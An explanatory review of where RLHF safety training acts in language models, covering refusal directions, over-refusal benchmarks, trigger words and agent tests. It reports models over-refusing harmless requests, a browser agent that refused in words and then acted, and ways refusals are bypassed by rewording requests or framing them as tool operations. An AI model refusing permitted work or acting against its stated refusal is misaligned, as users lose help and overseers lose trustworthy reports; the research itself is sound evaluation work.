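# Where RLHF safety training takes effect in a language model, and how researchers test it

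## How models are trained to refuse, and what "where" can mean

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and to behave safely in other ways. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. The training works in ordinary use, but the same model can refuse a request in one form and carry it out in another. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out where the training takes effect. "Where" is ambiguous in this context, and "shallow", the usual criticism of safety training, is even more ambiguous.

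### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, typically billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has just generated, so an answer that begins "I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal.

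Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. After each prediction, they adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues documents. It can produce refusals, since people often write them, but it has no strong tendency to do so. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that 68.6% of its outputs were harmful. The chat version, which had gone through safety training (researchers call such a model "aligned"), produced no harmful outputs.

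The steps in between took their standard form with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them in detail. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, using the same next-token procedure as before. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's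 weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

That last step has an explicit objective. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves performance on pretraining text, it is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π generates, r is the reward model's score, and E is an average over many prompts and answers. π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily that difference counts.

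The reward term makes refusals more frequent only where the reward model scores a refusal above a compliant answer, and the formula has no term for harm. InstructGPT, the standard example of RLHF, is a poor example of safety training because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used separate data for harmlessness, which crowdworkers produced by trying to provoke harmful answers and marking the worse of two replies. Models trained with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone were far easier to provoke than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also compares the two kinds of model, and its own training starts from the helpful-only one.

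Bai and colleagues also ran into over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Some of their early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They thought this happened because "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on every provocative prompt and is much easier to learn than being useful. Their data made the problem worse, because workers picked out the more harmful reply, which doesn't show the model what a very good reply looks like. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, still reports that the instruction tuning that makes attacks succeed less often also makes models refuse more benign prompts.

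The KL term limits how far training can move the model from its starting behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep training from exploiting errors in the reward model. If all refusals of a request get one score and all compliant answers get another, then at the exact optimum the odds of refusing equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the refusal score minus the compliance score and β is the weight on the KL term. For a model that starts out refusing a request 1% of the time, with β at 0.1, a gap of 1 in favour of refusing multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the refusal rate above 99%. If the gap is zero, as it might well be for a form of request missing from the reward model's data, the rate stays at 1%. The formula is only a guide, because real training stops short of the optimum and what a model learns from one request carries over to others.

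Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, as expected while the model changes only a little. They tentatively suggested that RLHF may mostly concentrate a model on behaviours it already had.

The formula averages over answers that the model itself generates. Once the model begins nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, compliant openings almost never come up in training, so the reward cannot correct what the model would write after them. Qi and colleagues give this as one reason why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

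### What studies of "RLHF" test

Many studies described as work on RLHF test models that were trained in other ways. Some models had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Others went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 chat models. They classified six (the Qwen and Yi models) as aligned by fine-tuning and seven (Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) as aligned by preference optimisation. More recently, *How I Aligned Your Model* used SFT and DPO, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, left out online reinforcement learning because its repeated rounds of generating and scoring answers would have confounded their comparison.

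How often a model gives unsafe answers depends partly on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 420 harmful prompts, most of them adversarially disguised, and it gave unsafe answers to 65.5%. The rate was 34.3% after training with plain SFT, 6.7% with SFT on examples that included written-out reasoning, and 1.2% with ORPO, a relative of DPO. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the training data differed somewhat as well as the method. The order of the training stages also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models can lose refusals in DPO that they learned in SFT, and that they lose fewer if the last 500 million tokens of pretraining contained safety material. A finding about "an RLHF model" may therefore reflect a single training stage other than RLHF.

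Some developers have also moved away from refusal as the goal of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's training for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise rewards helping the user, directly or indirectly. The refusal rate of a model trained this way measures only part of the effect of its safety training.

### Four meanings of "where"

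Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. The attention part, made up of parallel units called heads, adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, whose parameters are the MLP weights, transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. In a chat model, a chat template of fixed marker tokens separates the user's message from the assistant's answer. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the markers between the two, after the model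 has processed the whole request but before it writes anything.

"Where does safety training take effect?" can mean several things. Some researchers ask which requests and settings trigger refusal. They change a word, a language or an assigned role and measure the refusal rate, which they can do through a public chat window. Others ask at which output tokens the aligned model differs from the base model, and they need token probabilities from both. Still others look for the activations or weights that underlie refusal, which requires access to the model's internals. In a commercial product, the refusal may also come from a filter on the inputs or outputs. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes such filters from the model itself.

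The answers to these questions can all be correct for the same refusal. Certain words in a request might raise an activation in the middle layers, that activation might make the model more likely to open with "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal might follow from that opening by ordinary text prediction. One study would then report a trigger word, another a direction in the residual stream, and a third an effect on the first few tokens.

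### Three meanings of "shallow"

Qi and colleagues use "shallow safety alignment" in a narrow sense, for training that changes the base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. Other writers call safety training shallow because refusal depends on surface cues, such as alarming vocabulary, rather than on what the user wants. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive replies, uses the word in a third sense, for safety that depends on surface-level refusal behaviour rather than on whether the output is safe.

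In the remaining sense, refusal depends on few components, or a small intervention undoes it. Nguyen and colleagues list claims of this sort, including that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models, that 5% of neurons have over 90% of the causal effect, and that a single neuron is enough to bypass safety. The usual evidence that refusal is easily undone comes from Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and saw the rate of harmful answers rise from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The speed of this change is not evidence that the safety behaviour sat in a small part of the network, because fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout it.

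A model could be shallow in tokens without being shallow in cues, or the reverse. A model that is shallow only in tokens might recognise a burglar's question however he phrases it, even though its training affected nothing past the opening sentence of the reply. One that is shallow only in cues might decline any message containing the word "kill", including a programmer's question about killing a stalled process, but also stop halfway through an answer if the word appeared there.

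Nguyen and colleagues applied their training methods to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and measured how much the most influential attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to refusal. After plain SFT, the contributions were fairly even, so refusal did not depend on a few parts, but the model wrongly declined 36.0% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The base model had declined 0.4%. After SFT with written-out reasoning, a few feed-forward blocks contributed most, and wrong refusals fell to 0.8%. In this case, the model whose refusals depended on fewer parts was also less sensitive to alarming wording. This pattern is not universal, since the same reasoning-based training left wrong refusals at 42.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Still, the Gemma results show that evidence for one kind of shallowness cannot replace evidence for another.

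### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

An activation that is high whenever a model refuses may have nothing to do with the decision to refuse. It might, for instance, register that the text mentions weapons and affect only the choice of vocabulary. To test whether it affects the decision, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the model responds. The activation is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, distinguishes necessity ("which components must be intact") from sufficiency ("which components alone flip the call").

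Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference as a candidate refusal direction. This showed only a correlation, so they then intervened on the direction. When they erased it at every layer and token position, models refused fewer of the 100 harmful requests tested. When they added it while models processed harmless requests, models began to refuse those too, including one for the health benefits of yoga. They called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, a claim that later work partly disputes.

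*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why neither property implies the other, and the same reasoning applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses only if one component detects a dangerous topic and another detects a request for practical help. Each is necessary, because removing either one stops the refusal, but adding one alone doesn't cause a refusal. Now suppose either component can trigger the refusal by itself. Adding one is then sufficient, but removing one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. A researcher who ran only removal tests on the second model would conclude that neither component matters.

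Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components compensated for about 70% of the removed component's effect, so a removal test can badly understate a component's importance. They add that such results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a large enough push on an activation may produce refusals by a route the model never uses without intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls for three kinds of evidence: restoring a component restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to examples that weren't used to find it. Few studies of refusal meet all three criteria. The same logic applies outside the network, to a word in the request or the opening tokens of the reply.

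### Two early explanations of failed refusals

In 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were the leading models, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. Researchers still use both.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. Some requests put these aims in conflict, and the model can then follow one of the others at the expense of safety. Wei and colleagues attribute the conflict to the RLHF objective. Its reward term is supposed to make the model safe, while the KL term and the optional pretraining term keep the model close to its earlier version. This creates a trade-off even during safety training, and a larger model trained with the same objective has it too. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining to remove it. *Similar Models Learn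 Differently* later reported that safety material late in pretraining protected refusals, which fits that suggestion but doesn't prove that the RLHF objective causes the conflict.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. If a model can understand a request but has seen no safety examples like it, it may respond as though it had never had safety training. In the formula above, such a request never had a reward gap favouring refusal. Scale can make this worse, since new abilities let a model understand more kinds of requests that safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 could follow requests in formats that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, with fewer safeguards than usual.

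Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of these models, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The explanations also overlap. A failure under an unusual instruction can count as either, so it is hard to imagine a failure that fits neither. Mismatched generalisation is easier to test. If it is right, models should refuse a harmful request less often as its wording moves away from the safety examples while its intent stays the same. A natural extension is that they should refuse a harmless request more often as its wording moves towards those examples.

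## Tests that change the wording of a request

If safety training covers only some kinds of text, as Wei and colleagues suggested, refusal should depend on a request's wording as well as its intent. Researchers test this with minimal pairs, which are two requests that differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible. Some pairs keep the intent and change the words, such as a harmful request written with and without alarming vocabulary. Others change the intent and keep the wording as close as possible, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a stalled computer program. A trigger cue is a word, phrase or feature of the setting that makes refusal more likely regardless of intent.

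### A worked example

Suppose a researcher combines both designs, sends a model 100 requests of each of four kinds and counts the refusals. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Refusals per 100 requests | With cue words | Without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 30 |
| Harmless | 40 | 2 |

Alarming cue words add 65 refusals per 100 harmful requests (95 − 30) and 38 per 100 harmless ones (40 − 2). The cue effect is the average of the two, 51.5 points, which gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight. Harmful intent adds 55 refusals per 100 requests with cue words (95 − 40) and 28 per 100 without them (30 − 2). The average intent effect is 41.5 points, so this model responds to both intent and cue words, but somewhat more to the words.

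Cue words raise refusal by 65 points in harmful requests and by 38 points in harmless ones, and the 27-point difference is the interaction. The same interaction means that intent matters more when the cue words are present, since harmful intent raises refusal by 55 points with them and by 28 without them. An interaction of this kind depends on the scale used. The cue words multiply the odds of refusal by about 44 for harmful requests and 33 for harmless ones, so their effect is much more even when measured in odds than in points.

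Many safety evaluations compare harmful requests in blunt language with harmless requests in ordinary language. In the example, the gap between them is 93 points (95 − 2), which is the sum of the average effects of intent and vocabulary. This comparison can't show how much each contributes, because a model that responded only to intent or only to vocabulary could produce the same gap. To separate the effects, a researcher also needs to test harmful requests in ordinary language and harmless requests in blunt language. Few studies test all four combinations on the same models with comparable requests.

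### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of harmless requests with cue words. It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or private details about a fictional character. The team edited these questions as little as possible to produce 200 clearly unsafe counterparts. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

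With Meta's original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed something violent in an explicitly safe context. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions. Mistral's 7B model fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions.

Röttger and colleagues blamed lexical overfitting, meaning that the models had learned crude rules such as refusing any request that contains "killing". They suspected that such words had appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data. This explanation fits some failures poorly. Most of GPT-4's full refusals were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters, and it refused 52% of those questions.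 They look improper more because of the kind of information they ask for than because of any one word.

Newer models make few mistakes on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from the October 2025 release of a Stanford leaderboard, where 1 is a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.96 and DeepSeek's R1 0.95. The test also includes unsafe questions, and a model can lose points by answering them, so these scores are not refusal rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a database entry with results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, which means it no longer distinguishes between good models.

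Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result on XSTest does not show that a model will do well more generally. The leaderboard supports this, since Grok-4 scored 0.97 on XSTest but 0.40 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The XSTest questions have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and harder test. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts and turn them into harmless lookalikes, then had three other models vote on whether each lookalike was harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison. In a check against expert labels, the voting models passed as safe 16% of the prompts that experts had labeled harmful. Few of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, so Cui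 and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the 80,000 are harmful. The hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it are high by construction and a poor guide to everyday use.

When 32 models were ranked by how often they refused, the order was nearly the same for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical orders). In the worked example, models with a higher figure for harmful requests with cue words would also have a higher figure for harmless requests with them. This pattern would be expected if developers had made models more likely to refuse requests with certain words or topics without making them much better at distinguishing harmful intent from harmless. The 32 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models in the same family usually refused fewer harmless prompts.

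Over-refusal remains common in some specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of 60 calls, made by running 12 benign biology prompts five times each. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of 180 calls, some of which used riskier prompts. The Claude figure may have little to do with the model's training. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and *RefusalBench* attributes these refusals to the route of access rather than to the weights.

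*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested choices between a gamble and a sure option. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, although the choice was the same. A safety filter that gives no reasons produced these refusals, so the result is evidence about the filter and not necessarily about the model behind it.

### Triggers in the training data

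Lexical overfitting is a claim about training data, so the natural test is to train a model on known data and see which harmless requests it starts to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They began with harmful requests that the training data paired with refusals. GPT-4o picked out the harmless events in each request and wrote a new version that kept only those. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, the team repeated the extraction.

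Xue and colleagues call the result a refusal trigger. It is broader than a trigger word because it is a whole request, with the setting and much of the phrasing of a harmful training example. GPT-4o then rephrased each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes only the wording and keeps every object, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of these, and Level 3 may drop any number.

The table gives refusal rates for two of the training runs. One run used a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals. Its training data mixed refusals, which got 20% of the weight, with ordinary answered requests. The other run trained the Llama 2 chat model only on refusals, each placed after a short affirmative opening.

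| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.63% | 71.37% | 22.18% | 94.73% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 70.56% | 16.63% | 94.35% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 64.26% | 14.86% | 91.97% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 45.38% | 3.21% | 61.85% |

The rise from 3.63% to 71.37% is good evidence that training on harmful requests can teach a model to refuse similar harmless ones. Refusal also falls as requests become less like the training data, which is what mismatched generalisation predicts. However, changing only the wording, at Level 1, lowers refusal by less than one point in both models. Refusal falls more when objects and events are removed. The models therefore seem to have learned to refuse certain situations, such as getting documents out of an office, more than particular words.

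The Llama 2 figures also overstate the effect of distance, because that model was already less likely to refuse the Level 3 versions before the new training. Training raised its refusal rate by about 73 percentage points for the triggers and 59 for Level 3. These gains differ by 14 points, while the rates after training differ by 33. For Llama 3, the gains were 68 and 43 points. Level 3 requests may also simply be vaguer, which would give a model less reason to refuse.

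A further experiment changed the answered requests in the mixture. With about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset, the Llama 3 model came to refuse 95.75% of grade-school maths problems, having refused none before. Alarming vocabulary can't explain those refusals, and the model seems to have come close to refusing by default. Xue and colleagues then replaced the Alpaca examples with just 248 answered requests based on the triggers. Refusals of maths problems fell to 0.99%, and refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, still well above the 16.83% before any safety training. The share of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that the model didn't refuse rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

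A few harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones prevented more over-refusal than thousands of unrelated ones. This supports the idea behind lexical overfitting, that a model needs to see suspicious-looking material used harmlessly, although here that material was situations as much as words.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify responses. When Röttger and colleagues tried a similar method on XSTest, it counted GPT-4's condolences to the owner of a dead hamster as a refusal because they began with "I'm sorry". Such errors could shift the rates somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 70 points.

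### The effect of a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed only one word of a request. They tested eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and gave each model every request at least ten times to estimate how likely the model was to refuse.

In one experiment, researchers took harmful requests that the models sometimes answered and inserted a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request. On 130 requests common to all eight models, adding the word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, the rate rose about 30 points when the word was at the start or end and 18 when it was in the middle.

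Another experiment used harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset that the model tended to refuse. It replaced a word that contributed to the request's meaning with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Replacing one such word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

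To extend this to the whole vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues used a quicker measure than counting refusals. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B often refused. Just before the answer began, they measured how far the word had shifted the model's internal state along a direction associated with refusal. A word's score is its average shift over the 48 requests. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest, while words for a literary tone scored lowest. Words that the researchers had expected to lower refusal, such as those suggesting an educational or professional purpose, did not reliably do so.

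The scores predict behaviour fairly well. Words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points on requests not used in the scoring, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. Each of the other seven models had its own table, and the rank correlation between a word's score and its actual effect on refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

A word's score depends on the requests used to measure it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the scan on harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. Rankings also differ between models, although 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight.

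A more basic problem with inserting words is that it may change the intent of the request. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat to name the word that didn't belong. It did so reliably for only 55 of 321 requests with the word at the start and 105 with it in the middle, but for 267 with it at the end. Yet when they added the ten highest-scoring words to the end of harmless requests, which raised refusal by 37 points compared with neutral words, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A person who saw a slur at the end of a recipe request might also question the writer's intent. Replacing words with synonyms is a cleaner test, and its effects are generally smaller.

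Replacing cue words also lowered refusal of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 4 points. About a quarter of requests could not be reworded this way because every word with the same meaning also had a harmful association, as with "self-harm". In these cases the cue word is also the plainest statement of the intent, so the test has no version of the harmful request without cue words.

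Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether safety training creates these sensitivities. Testing this would require a comparison with base models or with checkpoints saved during safety training. They also used only English words and requests.

### An audit of two harmful test sets

Most published figures on how well models refuse harmful requests depend on a few public test sets. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two of the most popular, AdvBench and HarmBench. They found that both sets repeat openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught", and they think even unskilled wrongdoers would rarely use such phrases.

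They also found many near-duplicates in AdvBench. They converted each request into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were near-identical to another item. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The comparison is a little unfair, because GSM8K's problems are built around varied stories, while AdvBench consists of short commands, many with the same opening. Still, a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its near-copies, so AdvBench provides much less evidence than 520 distinct requests would. Golchin and Wetter had 207 items left after removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9.

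They then rewrote the requests to remove the overt cues while trying to preserve the intent, and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On AdvBench, the models gave harmful help with an average of 3.86% of the original requests and 87.54% of the rewritten ones. For HarmBench, the averages were 10.55% before rewriting and 79.10% after it. On StrongREJECT, which Golchin and Wetter had not used in designing the method, the average went from 3.54% to 88.06%. The lowest rate for any model on any of the rewritten sets was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench.

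Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on the cues and much less on the malicious intent. This conclusion holds only if the rewritten requests are as harmful as the originals, which is far from obvious, because a request can become acceptable by losing the details that made it dangerous. They mainly guard against this by judging every answer against the original harmful purpose, so an answer to a request that has drifted from that purpose gets a safer rating. An answer to a rewritten request also has to be usable in the real world to count as harmful compliance, a condition they did not apply to answers to the originals. On average, between 98.1% and 99.6% of the unsafe answers met this condition, depending on the test set. This reasonably answers the worry that the rewriting removed the harm, although the evidence consists of ratings and nobody tested whether the answers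 would work.

The rewriting also changed the framing of the requests, which the paper treats as another kind of cue. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only one word in harmful requests with a synonym, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points. In the rewriting study, compliance rose by nearly 70 points on HarmBench and over 80 on AdvBench. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ and a single synonym leaves other cues in place, but it suggests that framing accounts for a good part of the larger effect. Testing requests with the new framing and the old vocabulary would have helped to separate the effects of the two. Testing harmless requests rewritten in the same way would have helped to show whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones without the cues.

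Researchers disagree about what should count as a cue. Golchin and Wetter include "without getting caught" on their list, but Zhang and colleagues regard deleting that phrase as a change to the request itself. The latter view seems right, because the phrase reveals something about the user's purpose, and a model that becomes more cautious after reading it is responding to evidence of intent. The audit shows that models often miss a harmful purpose when the user stops declaring it. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that the models refused the original requests merely because of their vocabulary.

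GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so it could have made the same mistake twice about whether a harmful purpose survived the rewriting. Golchin and Wetter checked its judgments against the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 answers. It agreed with them on safety in 90% of cases (95% confidence interval: 83% to 95%) and on practicality in 94%. The experts agreed with one another less often, in 82% of cases on safety and 77% on practicality. High agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the answers belong in one category, which may have raised the judge's figures, especially for practicality. Judging errors still can't explain the main result. If the judge were wrong in 17% of cases, and every error counted a safe answer as unsafe, mean compliance on AdvBench would still be about 70%.

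Golchin and Wetter both work for Labelbox, which sells data and data-labelling services to AI developers and stands to gain if its customers lose faith in free public test sets. This is a good reason to check the work carefully, though it is not evidence of a mistake. They published their prompts and settings, and shared the results with the developers of the affected models. Anyone can repeat the duplicate count on the public files. They conclude that low harmful compliance on AdvBench or HarmBench is weak evidence of how a model will respond to the same purpose expressed in other words. The rise in compliance is enough to support this conclusion, whichever cue caused it. Their suggestion that developers' private evaluations and training data have the same flaw is more speculative, because they inferred it from the models' behaviour without seeing either.

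## Tests that keep the request and change the setting

These tests give a model the same harmful request in different settings, such as a chat window, a task with access to a company's database, or another language. The model should still refuse if safety training taught it to recognise harm, but it may refuse less often outside ordinary English chats if training only taught it how to behave in them.

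### Why a refusal in chat may not carry over to tools

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a database. A program gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and settings. The program runs the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply.

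The model writes tool calls token by token like any other text, so nothing in its architecture exempts them from safety training, but the training data might. In a chat, the model refuses by writing a certain kind of reply, and people compare these replies and reward models score them. An agent can write such a reply and still make the harmful call. If few of the scored examples contained tool calls, training may never have rewarded the model for withholding one. This would be a case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. Their other explanation, competing objectives, may also apply, because the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) often includes an instruction to use tools. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers carried refusal training over from chatbots to agents, where it fits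 poorly.

An agent also has more chances to fail to refuse. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing at each step of a task, independent of the other steps. Over ten steps, it would refuse at all ten in only about 35% of runs.

### The same tasks in a chat window and a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, compared chat and agent behaviour in eight leading models of 2024. Their Browser Agent Red teaming Toolkit (BrowserART) contains 100 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a web browser, each with a chat version. For example, when the chat version asks for a manipulative email, the browser version also gives an address to send it to. In the main comparison, the team did not disguise the requests.

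GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67%. Rates were much lower for agents running on Gemini 1.5 Pro (25%), o1-mini (24%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22%), o1-preview (13%), Claude 3 Opus (11%) and Llama 3.1 405B (10%). Refusals fell least from chat to browser for Opus and Llama, so a large drop was not inevitable even for models of that time. GPT-4o judged most of the results and made errors in both directions, but these could hardly explain its own 62-point gap.

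Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the setting weakened the models' resistance. When they gave the models dummy tools but no browser, the models resisted about as well as in plain chat. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, to imitate the long inputs that agents receive, only Gemini became more compliant. Neither tools nor length alone explains the drop in most models. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers had done no safety training on agent tasks, which combine the two. They did not separately test the other parts of the setting, such as the agent's instructions and the record of its past actions.

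Some agents refused a request in words and then acted on it anyway. One GPT-4o agent, asked for a guide to smuggling cash, twice replied that it couldn't assist and then clicked the search button. In a chat, either reply would have ended the exchange, but the agent program ran the model again.

Newer models show the same pattern, though the size of the drop varies. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 pairs of harmful requests, one stated directly and the other as tool operations. With the tool version, the refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% in DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests in plain chat but often failed to refuse similar requests in two versions with tools.

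These comparisons change some of the wording along with the setting. In *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, models still refused most requests for hate speech but complied with more than 50% of requests involving fraud or discrimination. Fraud can look like routine office work when it is written as a series of operations, while hateful text is offensive however it is requested. Part of the drop in refusals may therefore come from removing cues in the direct request that trigger refusal, rather than from the tools.

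### What the GAP benchmark measures

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked whether a model's words disagreed with its tool calls in the same run. In February 2026 they tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios that asked for restricted data. They wrote each scenario in two versions, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal, which made 84 harmful prompts per model. They ran every prompt nine times under each of three system prompts. After adding a smaller set of legitimate requests and removing failed runs, they had 17,420 data points.

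The neutral system prompt gave the model a role and told it to use the available tools to help. The safety-reinforced version also told it to check that an action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling the tool. The tool-encouraging version told the model to call its tools first and to use all of them.

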